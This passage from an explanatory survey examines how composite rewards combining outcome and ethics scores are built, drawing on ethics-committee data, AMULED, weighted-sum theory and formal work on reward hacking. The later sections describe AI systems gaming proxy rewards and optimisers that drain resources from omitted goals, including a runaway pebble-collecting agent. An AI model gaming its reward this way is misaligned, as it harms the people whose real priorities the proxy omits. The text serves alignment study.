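| Constraint | *Safe RLHF* | Yes, between responses, because the limit is an average | The limit, the starting multiplier and its speed | Little, since the paper lists these settings for all three rounds |
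| Explicit rubric total | Gunjal and colleagues | Yes, even for essential criteria | The criteria and the weight of each category | Little, since the weights and training rubrics are public |
| Implicit rubric total | Gunjal and colleagues | It depends on the judge | The criteria, the judge and its instructions | How the judge weighs the criteria, which the developers don't know either |
| Veto, then weighted sum | Lai and colleagues | Not for a failure on safety, reasoning or accuracy | The threshold, the penalties and eight weights | How much the turn-by-turn scores count against the final diagnosis |

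## Turning ethics review into a training signal

Every aggregation rule described so far needs each component as a number, and ethics boards seldom produce numbers. They approve or refuse a project, set conditions and write down their reasons. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, describe the usual opinions as favourable, unfavourable or, more commonly, provisional. A provisional opinion comes with a list of changes the researchers must make before the committee will approve the project. The committee reads a written plan, so its opinion covers the whole project, not the individual actions that the researchers or a model later take.

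### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most research boards consider only risks to a study's participants. Under United States rules, these institutional review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research, although many worries about AI concern those effects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a panel they set up at Stanford University to fill this gap. Their Ethics and Society Review considers risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Researchers can't receive grants from a large AI funding programme at the university until they have completed the review.

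The review works as follows:

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal, naming the ethical risks and explaining how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The funding programme selects the proposals that it wants to fund on merit.
3. At least two members of an academic panel read each selected proposal. Each member writes comments and gives a level of concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned).
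4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult projects, then decides which can go ahead and which need a reply from the researchers.
5. Researchers who must reply correspond or meet with the panel's chairs until they agree on a plan. As a last resort the panel can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

The level of concern is the closest thing to a reward in this process. The panel uses it to prioritise discussions and set cut-offs for requesting a reply, but never shows it to the researchers.

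In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for replies from all six teams with large grants and from ten of the 35 with small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, of whom 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are self-reported, and a few of the researchers had applied to the programme because of the review. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, although others expected to make changes later.

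One of the larger projects was to build AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system could raise its reward by focusing on the students who were easiest to retain and neglecting those most likely to drop out, often students from poorer families. Reviewers who scored the tutor's replies one at a time could easily have missed this flaw in the reward function, because each reply might have been fine.

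Some researchers also complained that they couldn't tell from the written comments how serious the panel thought an issue was. A developer turning those comments into penalties would therefore struggle to decide how large each penalty should be. Another researcher, an engineer, worried that letting the panel reject proposals would turn grant review into a weighted score of scientific merit plus social good. A composite reward would treat the panel's judgement in much the same way, as one term in a weighted score.

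No published system appears to train on a formal ethics board's scores, and research combining language models with ethics committees has so far been more modest. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the risks, benefits and other details that reviewers need from Japanese research documents. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* tested Gemini and DeepSeek on anonymised cases from the Committee on Publication Ethics. Both studies evaluate existing models, and neither uses a board's verdicts as a reward.

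A lack of data may partly explain this. McWhirter and Eckstein report in *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia* that Australian ethics committees don't publish their decisions, whereas New Zealand's do. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) estimates that only about a quarter of the papers with human participants at two leading AI conferences reported independent ethical review.

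### From a verdict to a reward

To train a model on an ethics board's judgements with reinforcement learning, a developer needs scores that differ between responses. Reviewers would therefore have to judge individual responses or write criteria that someone can apply to them. A single verdict on the whole system would not work as a reward, because every response in a GRPO group would get the same ethics score, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it out.

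Ethics boards don't have time to judge many responses. Trace and Kolstoe report that England has 67 committees under its Health Research Authority, and each reviews about six studies at a monthly four-hour meeting. That makes about 4,800 reviews a year. At that pace, the committees together would need 22 years to label the 106,000 examples used to train the safety model for DeepSeek-R1, but less than six weeks to label the 518 responses that Mu and colleagues used to improve the instructions for their automated judge. A chatbot's answer is quicker to assess than a clinical trial, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. Even so, boards could more plausibly help calibrate an automated judge than label a full training set.

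The developer must next turn verdicts into numbers, which could be 1 for a favourable opinion, 0.5 for a provisional one and 0 for an unfavourable one. This scale places a provisional opinion halfway between the other two, but it may be much closer to approval. In one exercise that Trace and Kolstoe analysed, ten committees asked a research team for a written response, and eight then approved the study. The developer could instead treat unfavourable opinions as vetoes, which avoids having to place provisional opinions on a scale but discards the conditions attached to them.

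A rubric could keep the conditions by turning each one into a criterion, such as "makes the limits of confidentiality clear". Each criterion would then need a weight, and the number of committees that raise an issue is a poor guide to its importance. When 20 English committees reviewed a study of sleep boxes for newborn babies, 12 commented on typing errors, formatting and similar points in the information for participants, while 10 commented on the scientific justification. Weights based on these counts would rank the typing and formatting points above the scientific justification.

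Sorting reviewers' comments into categories is easier, and people can agree closely on the categories even when reviewers disagree about what to write. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in researchers' statements and panel feedback into 14 themes, and a second person independently sorted a sample. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.96 across the themes.

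Because reviewers can't score every response during training, a model has to imitate them. A developer could fit a preference model to the board's comparisons, or give a language model the board's criteria and some decided cases. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that boards compile summaries of the cases they have decided, so that later members can follow precedent. These summaries could also serve as examples for an automated judge. They would describe research proposals, though, so the judge would have to extend the board's reasoning to cases the board never considered, such as an answer to a frightened patient.

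Finally, the developer has to check the automated judge against fresh reviews of the trained model's responses. High accuracy on ordinary responses isn't enough. Suppose the judge is right about 98 responses in 100 but gives its highest scores to the other two, which reviewers would reject. If the model learns to give whichever of 50 possible responses scores highest, then about 64 per cent of the time it will give a response that reviewers would reject, because that is the chance that at least one of the 50 is overrated. Reviewers should judge the responses before seeing the automated scores, and the developer should repeat the check as training changes the model's behaviour.

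### How far reviewers agree

The agreement between human reviewers limits how well any model can imitate them. The Health Research Authority measures this agreement in its Shared Ethical Debate exercises, in which it sends the same real application to many committees and compares their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises, along with data from a research team that presented one trial to 12 committees without telling them about the comparison.

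Their consistency score is the share of a committee's themes that more than half of the committees raised. The average was 0.23 for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleep-box study and 0.32 for the trial presented to 12 committees, a comparison of two ways of feeding preterm babies around blood transfusions. Of the 130 themes raised about the herbal medicine trial, only eight came from more than half of the committees. The score counts comments about minor paperwork as well as serious objections, so it probably understates agreement on what matters most.

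Verdicts are easier to compare than themes. The last column of the table below gives the chance that two committees picked at random from an exercise reached the same verdict.

| Application | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine, England | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep boxes, England | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
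| Preterm babies, England | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable (final opinions) | 59% |
| Reuse of trial data with broad consent, Australia | 6 | 2 approved, 2 asked for revisions, 2 rejected | 20% |
| Reuse of trial data where consent was silent, Australia | 12 | 10 asked for revisions, 2 rejected | 70% |

The last two rows come from an exercise described in *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC). CT:IQ, an Australian clinical trials organisation, asked more than 180 committees to review a mock request to reuse data about the quality of life of parents with preterm babies. Only 18 returned their deliberations. The even split among the six committees in the broad-consent group is striking, but the group is very small.

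Each row covers one application, so these figures can't give a general rate of agreement. Trace and Kolstoe note that earlier studies found committees relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. If that holds, a veto based on final opinions would be more reliable than a rubric based on reasons, although the rubric would give the model much more information about what to change.

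Some disagreement might disappear if reviewers could ask questions. The committees in the two debate exercises had no chance to talk to the researchers, who had already tried to address many of the committees' concerns about the herbal medicine trial. Other disagreements are matters of principle. All three committees that refused the trial with preterm babies objected to its opt-out consent, under which babies would be enrolled unless their parents declined. More reviewers or clearer forms wouldn't settle whether that kind of consent is acceptable.

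Vanessa Warren, a lead author of the Australian report, argues in the ARDC article that committees shouldn't all reach identical decisions, because ethics review should fit its local context. This aim is reasonable when each committee decides its own cases, but a model with one composite reward won't vary by local context unless its developers build that in.

### Criteria from experts and models from their fields

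*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the medical benchmark that Gunjal and colleagues used, shows how expert judgement can be applied to individual responses. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. If a conversation's positive criteria add up to 20 points, a response that earns 15 of them but makes an error worth −8 scores 7 / 20, or 0.35.

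The team also had physicians judge whether responses met a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed were especially important. GPT-4.1, the automated judge, scored 0.71 against the physicians on macro F1, a measure on which guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. In five of seven subject areas, it matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. This also means that physicians often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. HealthBench criteria include accuracy, completeness and communication, so they cover more of clinical judgement than an ethics review would.

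Another approach derives rewards from models that specialists already use. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object that programmers usually set ethical penalties by intuition and trial and error. They point to rewards for self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000. For a simulated drone that drops aid after a disaster, they instead based the reward on a published model's predictions of deaths, people affected and damage costs, multiplied together. They report that such rewards were more consistent and performed better than hand-set ones across three simulated tasks.

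The method still involves moral choices. Multiplying the three predictions treats them as equally important, and the predicted damage costs rise with an area's GDP, so wealth can raise an area's priority for aid. A disaster ethicist might well object to that, but would have to examine the formula to notice it.

### Simulated moral feedback

In *AMULED*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026) replaced human reviewers with a language model. They first trained a simulated agent on a practical task, then prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge the agent's possible actions from five moral perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. Each perspective gave every action a score between 0 and 1, and a formula merged the five sets of scores into a reward. This reward replaced the one for the practical task, so only a KL penalty, which kept the agent close to its original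 behaviour, still held it to that task.

In the FindMilk task, a robot crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk. The grid also contains five crying babies and six sleeping babies. If the robot passes through a baby's square, it comforts a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Training | Steps to milk | Crying babies passed | Sleeping babies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
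| Practical task only (the base policy) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Hand-written ethical reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| One prompt to act as a "moral" agent | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The moral feedback cut the number of sleeping babies woken from 3.8 to 0.6 and barely lengthened the route. A hand-written reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one did better without a language model. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a reward for this task is easy to write. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's responses sometimes identified a sleeping baby on the right, described waking it as wrong, and still recommended going right because the milk was in that direction.

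The driving task was harder to specify. The agent had to avoid other cars, stay in its lane where possible and rescue elderly people trapped in traffic. The hand-written reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and led to 19.1 rescues and 12.5 collisions per run. AMULED had 13.6 rescues and 2.0 collisions, compared with 5.9 and 1.0 for the base policy. This is a better argument for simulated feedback, but the comparison used only one set of hand-written weights, and a smaller rescue bonus might have closed much of the gap.

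The paper's headline percentages compare AMULED with agents trained on "human" feedback, which came from scripted policies rather than people. Those policies followed ethical rules set by the researchers. Dubey and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether real people would approve of AMULED's choices.

### Lay judges and expert scores

The Ethical Decision Head used only two human judges. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the simulated car's frequent departures from the casualty-minimising rulebook to these judges' values. Without the human feedback, the car's accuracy against the rulebook peaked at 90.3 per cent. The car could therefore learn the rulebook from a suitable reward, but this result doesn't establish why the human feedback changed its behaviour.

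Other results in the paper suggest that the preference model was badly trained. The car trained with human feedback did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, though the rulebook required it in half of them. It seems unlikely that the two raters preferred another action every time. The learned reward also levelled off while performance against the rulebook kept falling, which the researchers describe as overfitting to noise in the human preferences. They did not keep agreement statistics from when they developed the rulebook, and caution that their findings apply only to these two raters.

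Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, combined a reward from users with one from an expert evaluator. Their task had nothing to do with ethics. A model asked non-experts a series of questions about a website they wanted, then another model wrote the requirements. The reward for each session was

R = average of (progress + user score) + 0.5 × outcome

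The user score is a penalty equal to the share of questions that the user answered with "don't care". The expert part has two scores. The progress score measures whether each answer brought the requirements closer to the user's real intention, and the outcome score measures the share of intended requirements in the final document. A language model simulated the users during training, and language models also did the expert scoring.

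Before this training, the documents met 52.7 per cent of the intended requirements on average. The figure rose to 53.6 per cent with the user reward alone and 55.9 per cent with both rewards. On the three parts of the document that weren't included in training, the user reward alone lowered the average from 50.0 to 48.7 per cent, and adding the expert reward raised it to 51.8 per cent. A user can tell whether a question is annoying but may not notice what the questions have missed, which would explain why the expert scores helped. An ethics reviewer's scores could help in the same way, but this expert marked against a hidden document that gave the right answer, which an ethics board would not have.

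### Combining reviewers who disagree

If two Stanford panellists give a project concern levels of 1 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had been moderately worried. The panel can discuss the disagreement, but a training reward based on the average does not reflect it.

Comparisons also hide disagreement, though less obviously. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that when developers pool judgements from people who hold different values or apply different criteria, a standard preference model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Few developers choose this rule on purpose, and it can give surprising results.

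For example, suppose three of five reviewers rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But if the reviewers compare all three pairs equally often, A wins six of its ten comparisons and B wins seven of its ten comparisons under this count:

- A beats B three times and C three times, for 6 wins.
- B beats A twice and C five times, for 7 wins.
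- C beats A twice and B never, for 2 wins.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks B first. It estimates the chance that a reviewer prefers A to B at about 42 per cent, but the true figure is 60 per cent. If the developer had left out C, which no reviewer ranked first, the model would have ranked A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that reviewers may disagree, and a cautious developer can train on the low end of the range. In their experiments on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this made the preference model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

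*Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) considers how to train an agent when moral theories disagree. A developer could multiply each theory's score by the probability that the theory is right and add the results, but this is linear scalarisation again, and the theories' scores have no common scale. The paper therefore tests two voting methods. Nash voting gives each theory a limited number of votes, in proportion to its probability, and more of them go to the decisions with the highest stakes under that theory. Variance voting rescales the theories' preferences so that they vary by the same amount. Nash voting can miss a compromise that scores nearly as high under each theory as that theory's best option, and variance voting is better at finding one.

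AMULED uses a different rule, borrowed from methods for combining readings from several sensors. It measures the conflict between two sets of scores, m₁ and m₂, as

conflict = H((m₁ + m₂) / 2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread across the actions. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three theories give the first one 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with the remainder going to the second. The conflict between the first two theories is about 0.01, and the conflict between the first and third is about 0.53. The rule gives less credibility to a theory that conflicts with the others, adjusts for how much information each set of scores contains, and then merges them.

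Discounting a moral theory because it disagrees with the others builds in a preference for consensus, which a developer would have to defend on moral grounds. Discounting outliers makes sense for sensors, because a thermometer that disagrees with all the others is probably broken, but a dissenting moral theory may account for something the others omit.

The experimental support for the rule is also mixed. On FindMilk, Dubey and colleagues found that a plain average of the five perspectives woke 1.5 sleeping babies, compared with 0.6 under AMULED. A majority vote woke 0.9 and did not differ significantly from AMULED on any of the three measures. In the driving task, the plain average had the same number of collisions as AMULED (2.0), slightly fewer rescues and significantly fewer lane changes. The choice of rule affects behaviour, but neither task shows that the more elaborate rule is better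 than a simple vote.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that developers should choose such rules deliberately, using the theory of how groups make decisions. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be the wrong tool if the goal is to follow a particular moral theory. Using the theory directly would remove the disagreement among raters, but someone would still have to pick the theory. Bernstein and colleagues face the same problem of who should decide what is ethical. They use a panel of respected academics from many fields, and acknowledge that they have yet to include members of the affected communities.

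The score for the trial with preterm babies can depend heavily on the rule for combining the committees' decisions. In the end, nine committees approved the trial and three refused. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average is 0.75, a majority vote gives 1, and a rule that lets any committee veto the trial gives 0. All three refusals concerned opt-out consent, so a developer could instead score consent as a separate component of the reward. The committees would still disagree about consent, but the disagreement would be visible in a single weight that people could examine and debate.

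## What theory says about weighted sums

Even if the committees agreed and gave a developer reliable scores for every component, training on a weighted sum of those scores would still rule out certain compromises, whatever the weights. Theorems describe these limits exactly, but they rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

### Compromises that no weights select

A policy lies on the Pareto front if no other policy does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. A developer can ignore any policy off the front, because another policy improves on it without doing worse on any component. Moving from one policy on the front to another means doing worse on one component to do better on another.

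Take three policies with these average scores for outcome and ethics:

- the outcome policy: (1, 0)
- the balanced policy: (0.45, 0.45)
- the ethics policy: (0, 1)

All three policies are on the Pareto front. If outcome has weight w and ethics has weight 1 − w, their weighted rewards are w, 0.45 and 1 − w. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so one of the extremes always beats the balanced policy. Moving the ethics weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy from one extreme to the other, and the balanced policy isn't the best at any weight in between.

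On a graph of the two scores, the balanced policy lies just inside the straight line joining the extremes. If it scored 0.55 on both components, it would lie outside the line and would have the highest weighted sum whenever w was between 0.45 and 0.55. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that maximise a weighted sum for some set of weights. Where the front dips inwards, it contains policies that are not on the hull.

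*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports this failure in small simulated environments, where weighted sums had difficulty finding solutions in the dips. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, found more of them. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), each extreme policy falls short by 1 on one component, while the balanced policy falls short by only 0.55 on each, so this method chooses the balanced policy. The Chebyshev method still missed part of the front, and both methods lost some solutions they had found earlier in training.

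### Why randomising only partly helps

A system doesn't have to follow the same policy every time. Choosing between the two extreme policies by tossing a fair coin gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both components. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when policies can act at random, the set of achievable average scores has no dips, and weighted sums can reach every policy on the Pareto front. Language models usually choose their words at random, so this result seems to apply to them.

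Even when a mixture is achievable, a weighted sum does not single it out. With equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of the two have a reward of exactly 0.5, so the reward does not favor an even split. With any other weights, one extreme has the highest reward. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes the same limit for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the achievable scores form a shape with flat sides and a weighted sum recovers only its corners.

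A KL penalty does produce policies that mix answers. Suppose the three pairs of scores belong to three answers to one prompt, the weights are equal, and the starting model gives each answer with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives each extreme answer 38 per cent of the time and the balanced one 23 per cent. At β = 0.01, the balanced answer's share falls to 0.3 per cent.

Mixing is also unsuitable when every case must be acceptable. Suppose a hospital requires an ethics score of at least 0.4 for every patient. If it tosses the coin for each patient, the average score is 0.5, but about half of the patients get care that scores 0. The balanced policy meets the requirement if it scores 0.45 each time.

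*gTLO* (2022) explains that with a non-linear aggregation, scoring the average result differs from averaging the scores of individual results. For example, if the reward is the lower of the two components, the coin toss gets 0.5 when the rule is applied to its average scores, but 0 when the rule is applied to each patient and the results are then averaged. A weighted sum always gives the same result either way, so it can't distinguish the coin toss from a policy that scores 0.5 on both components for every patient. A developer who needs a minimum standard in each case should therefore apply the gate, veto or minimum to each response before averaging. *Safe RLHF* limited the average cost instead.

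These results don't show how often the problem arises in chatbots. That depends on whether the front for their outcome and ethics scores has dips, which we can only find out by measuring it. The result about randomising applies to the full set of random policies, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them.

### Absolute priority

Some people would reject any exchange rate between ethics and outcomes. Lexicographic priority compares answers on the more important component and uses the other only to break ties. If ethics comes first, an answer that scores 0.61 on ethics and 0 on outcome beats one that scores 0.60 on ethics and 1 on outcome.

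A weighted sum can match this rule only if the possible gains on the lesser component are bounded. If unequal ethics scores differ by at least δ and outcome scores differ by at most G, then with a weight of 1 on outcome and W on ethics, the higher ethics score always produces the higher total as long as W × δ is greater than G. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and ethics marks in steps of 0.1, any W above 10 works. If the outcome measure has no upper limit, as with revenue, a large enough gain will outweigh an ethics difference whatever the value of W. Any fixed W also fails if ethics scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

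*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to train search agents. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving evidence, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The retrieval bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But the bonus can outweigh a smaller difference between answers. An answer that scores 0.4 with full retrieval credit gets 0.65 and beats an answer that scores 0.6 with none. Before settling on 0.25, the researchers applied several weights to 4,480 saved attempts to see how each one affected the ranking of attempts at the same question.

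When every attempt at a question has the same answer score, only the retrieval bonus separates them. Under the usual GRPO formula, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the 0.25, so the bonus has as much influence as any reward could. Lexicographic priority requires the lesser component to break such ties.

A very large weight magnifies errors in the score it multiplies. If reviewers' marks vary by 0.02 for no good reason, then at W = 100 that variation changes the reward by 2, which is twice the full range of the outcome measure. Training would often respond to this noise instead of real differences in outcome.

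### Whether one number can express any goal

On continuous scales, no scalar function, weighted sum or otherwise, can represent lexicographic priority exactly. Each ethics score would need its own separate interval of numbers in which to rank outcomes, and the number line cannot hold that many intervals. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues use lexicographic priority as an argument against relying on a single reward. They were replying to *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward is a single number, which they write "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

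Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse of that last point, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They also object that weighted sums miss compromises on concave parts of the Pareto front, and that an agent trained on a single total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, including imitation and the acquisition of knowledge.

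Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects and goes on to invent technologies and found a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the hypothetical machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives would let people see which trade-off led to a bad decision and revise that trade-off, although they admit that this might not be enough to control a superhuman system. Separate objectives would restrain the pebble collector only if its designers had included the things it might destroy.

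The mathematical side of the dispute concerns an older claim by Richard Sutton, one of the authors of *Reward is Enough*. His reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out, whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between options, where an option is a probability distribution over possible histories. They prove that a reward for each step, with a suitable discount on later steps, can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

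1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: the preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

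Ethical goals can break several of these conditions. A reviewer who thinks justice and mercy are impossible to compare, rather than being indifferent between them, breaks completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

Giving ethics lexicographic priority over outcomes violates continuity. Suppose X and Y are equally ethical, X has the better outcome, and Z is less ethical than both. If a gamble between X and Z has any chance of Z, its average ethics score is lower than Y's, so it is worse than Y. With no chance of Z, the gamble is just X, which is better than Y. So no gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

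Putting a limit on an average violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues prove this with a small constrained problem. The same violation occurs in the numerical example below, where the goal is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average safety margin at 0 or above.

| Option | Helpfulness | Safety margin | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Y | 5 | −1 | No |
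| Z | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half X, half Z | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half Y, half Z | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose option X is better than option Y because Y breaks a limit, but when each is mixed with option Z in the same proportion, the mixture containing Y is better. No fixed scalar reward can express both preferences. *Safe RLHF* uses a limit of this kind and adjusts its multiplier during training, so training can work toward meeting the limit while using a single scalar reward at each step.

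These exceptions limit composite rewards less than they might seem to. Language models usually receive one reward for a complete response, and Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough when the reward can depend on the whole history. A scalar reward also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, using the lower of the outcome and ethics scores as the reward gives the balanced policy 0.45 and both extremes 0. A veto, a gate or a minimum can therefore express many goals that a weighted sum cannot.

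A proof that a suitable reward exists doesn't show how to find it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of 1 for each desired action and −1 for every other action can express any fixed behaviour, but a developer would have to know the right action in every situation to write that reward. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also doesn't establish whether training would find the best policy for the reward.

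### When two rewards form a hackable pair

If the proxy reward differs from the true reward, a developer needs to know whether raising one could lower the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this possibility a formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for policy π's average total reward under two reward functions. The functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

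J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the first reward and lowers the second. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. The proxy ranks these policies in the wrong order, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom would be safe, because the kitchen alone can never reverse the proxy's ranking.

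Two sets of weights on the same components can also form a hackable pair. In the medical example, the weights that emphasize outcomes rank answer A above answer B, and the weights that emphasize ethics reverse the order. If the second set represents the hospital's real priorities, training on the first can lower the true reward even though every component score is accurate.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies that depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. A composite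 with weights of 0.50 and 0.50 is therefore hackable if the true priorities are 0.51 and 0.49, provided training can move both average scores freely.

Considering only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic policies. But for any true reward and any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, the proxy can rank some policies as equal when the true reward does not.

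The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A loss of 0.001 in true reward counts as much as a catastrophic one, however unlikely training is to find the two policies. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The proofs assume a finite environment and don't cover the route training takes through the possible policies. Whether a small update lowers a component depends on how that component covaries with the total reward.

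*Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises two further objections. First, rewarding something unrelated to the goal can lower the true reward, but this arguably isn't reward hacking, because the score was never a reasonable proxy. Second, a definition needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred, because falling short of the best possible result isn't enough to count as hacking. Both objections seem right for everyday use of the term. The theorem is still a useful warning against certifying a composite as safe to maximise without limit just because its weights are nearly right. Skalse and colleagues recommend training on learned rewards in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

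### Goals left out of the reward

A wrong weight misstates how much a component matters, and leaving a component out gives it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises a reward covering only some of the things a person values. The person always benefits from more of each valued attribute, but all the attributes draw on limited resources. The machine can therefore increase the attributes in its reward by taking resources from those left out.

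Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with each value at 5.

Suppose the system starts at 1 for revenue, 5 for engagement, 5 for diversity and 7 for well-being, for a total of 18, and no value can go below 0. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it by raising both to about 7.1 and cutting the others to 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, the true utility rose at first and fell later, so early results could have reassured the designers.

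The general theorem is harsher. For any incomplete reward and any level of utility, however low, continued optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility to that level or below it. Three assumptions matter most:

- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact for every level of utility.
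- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The machine keeps going until its reward approaches the highest possible value.

Language models may not meet these assumptions. If every attribute has a score between 0 and 1, the possible loss is limited. Developers also stop training at some point, and a KL penalty discourages large changes. Some qualities rise together, so training for accuracy might also raise an honesty score that the reward omits. Developers can't use the theorem to calculate when the harm would begin, but it gives them a reason to ask which valued qualities compete with those in the reward.

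Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive three remedies. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. With diversity fixed at 5 and well-being at 7, raising revenue and engagement as far as possible brings each to about 3.6 and the total to 19.2. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to prevent changes in attributes that nobody has listed. A KL penalty is only a rough substitute, because it limits changes in the model's outputs in general, and a small change in outputs could still harm an omitted attribute.

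Another remedy is to update the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes where a little more effort would currently add the most utility. This guarantees improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them free to change its reward. If the machine can waste resources, it could destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

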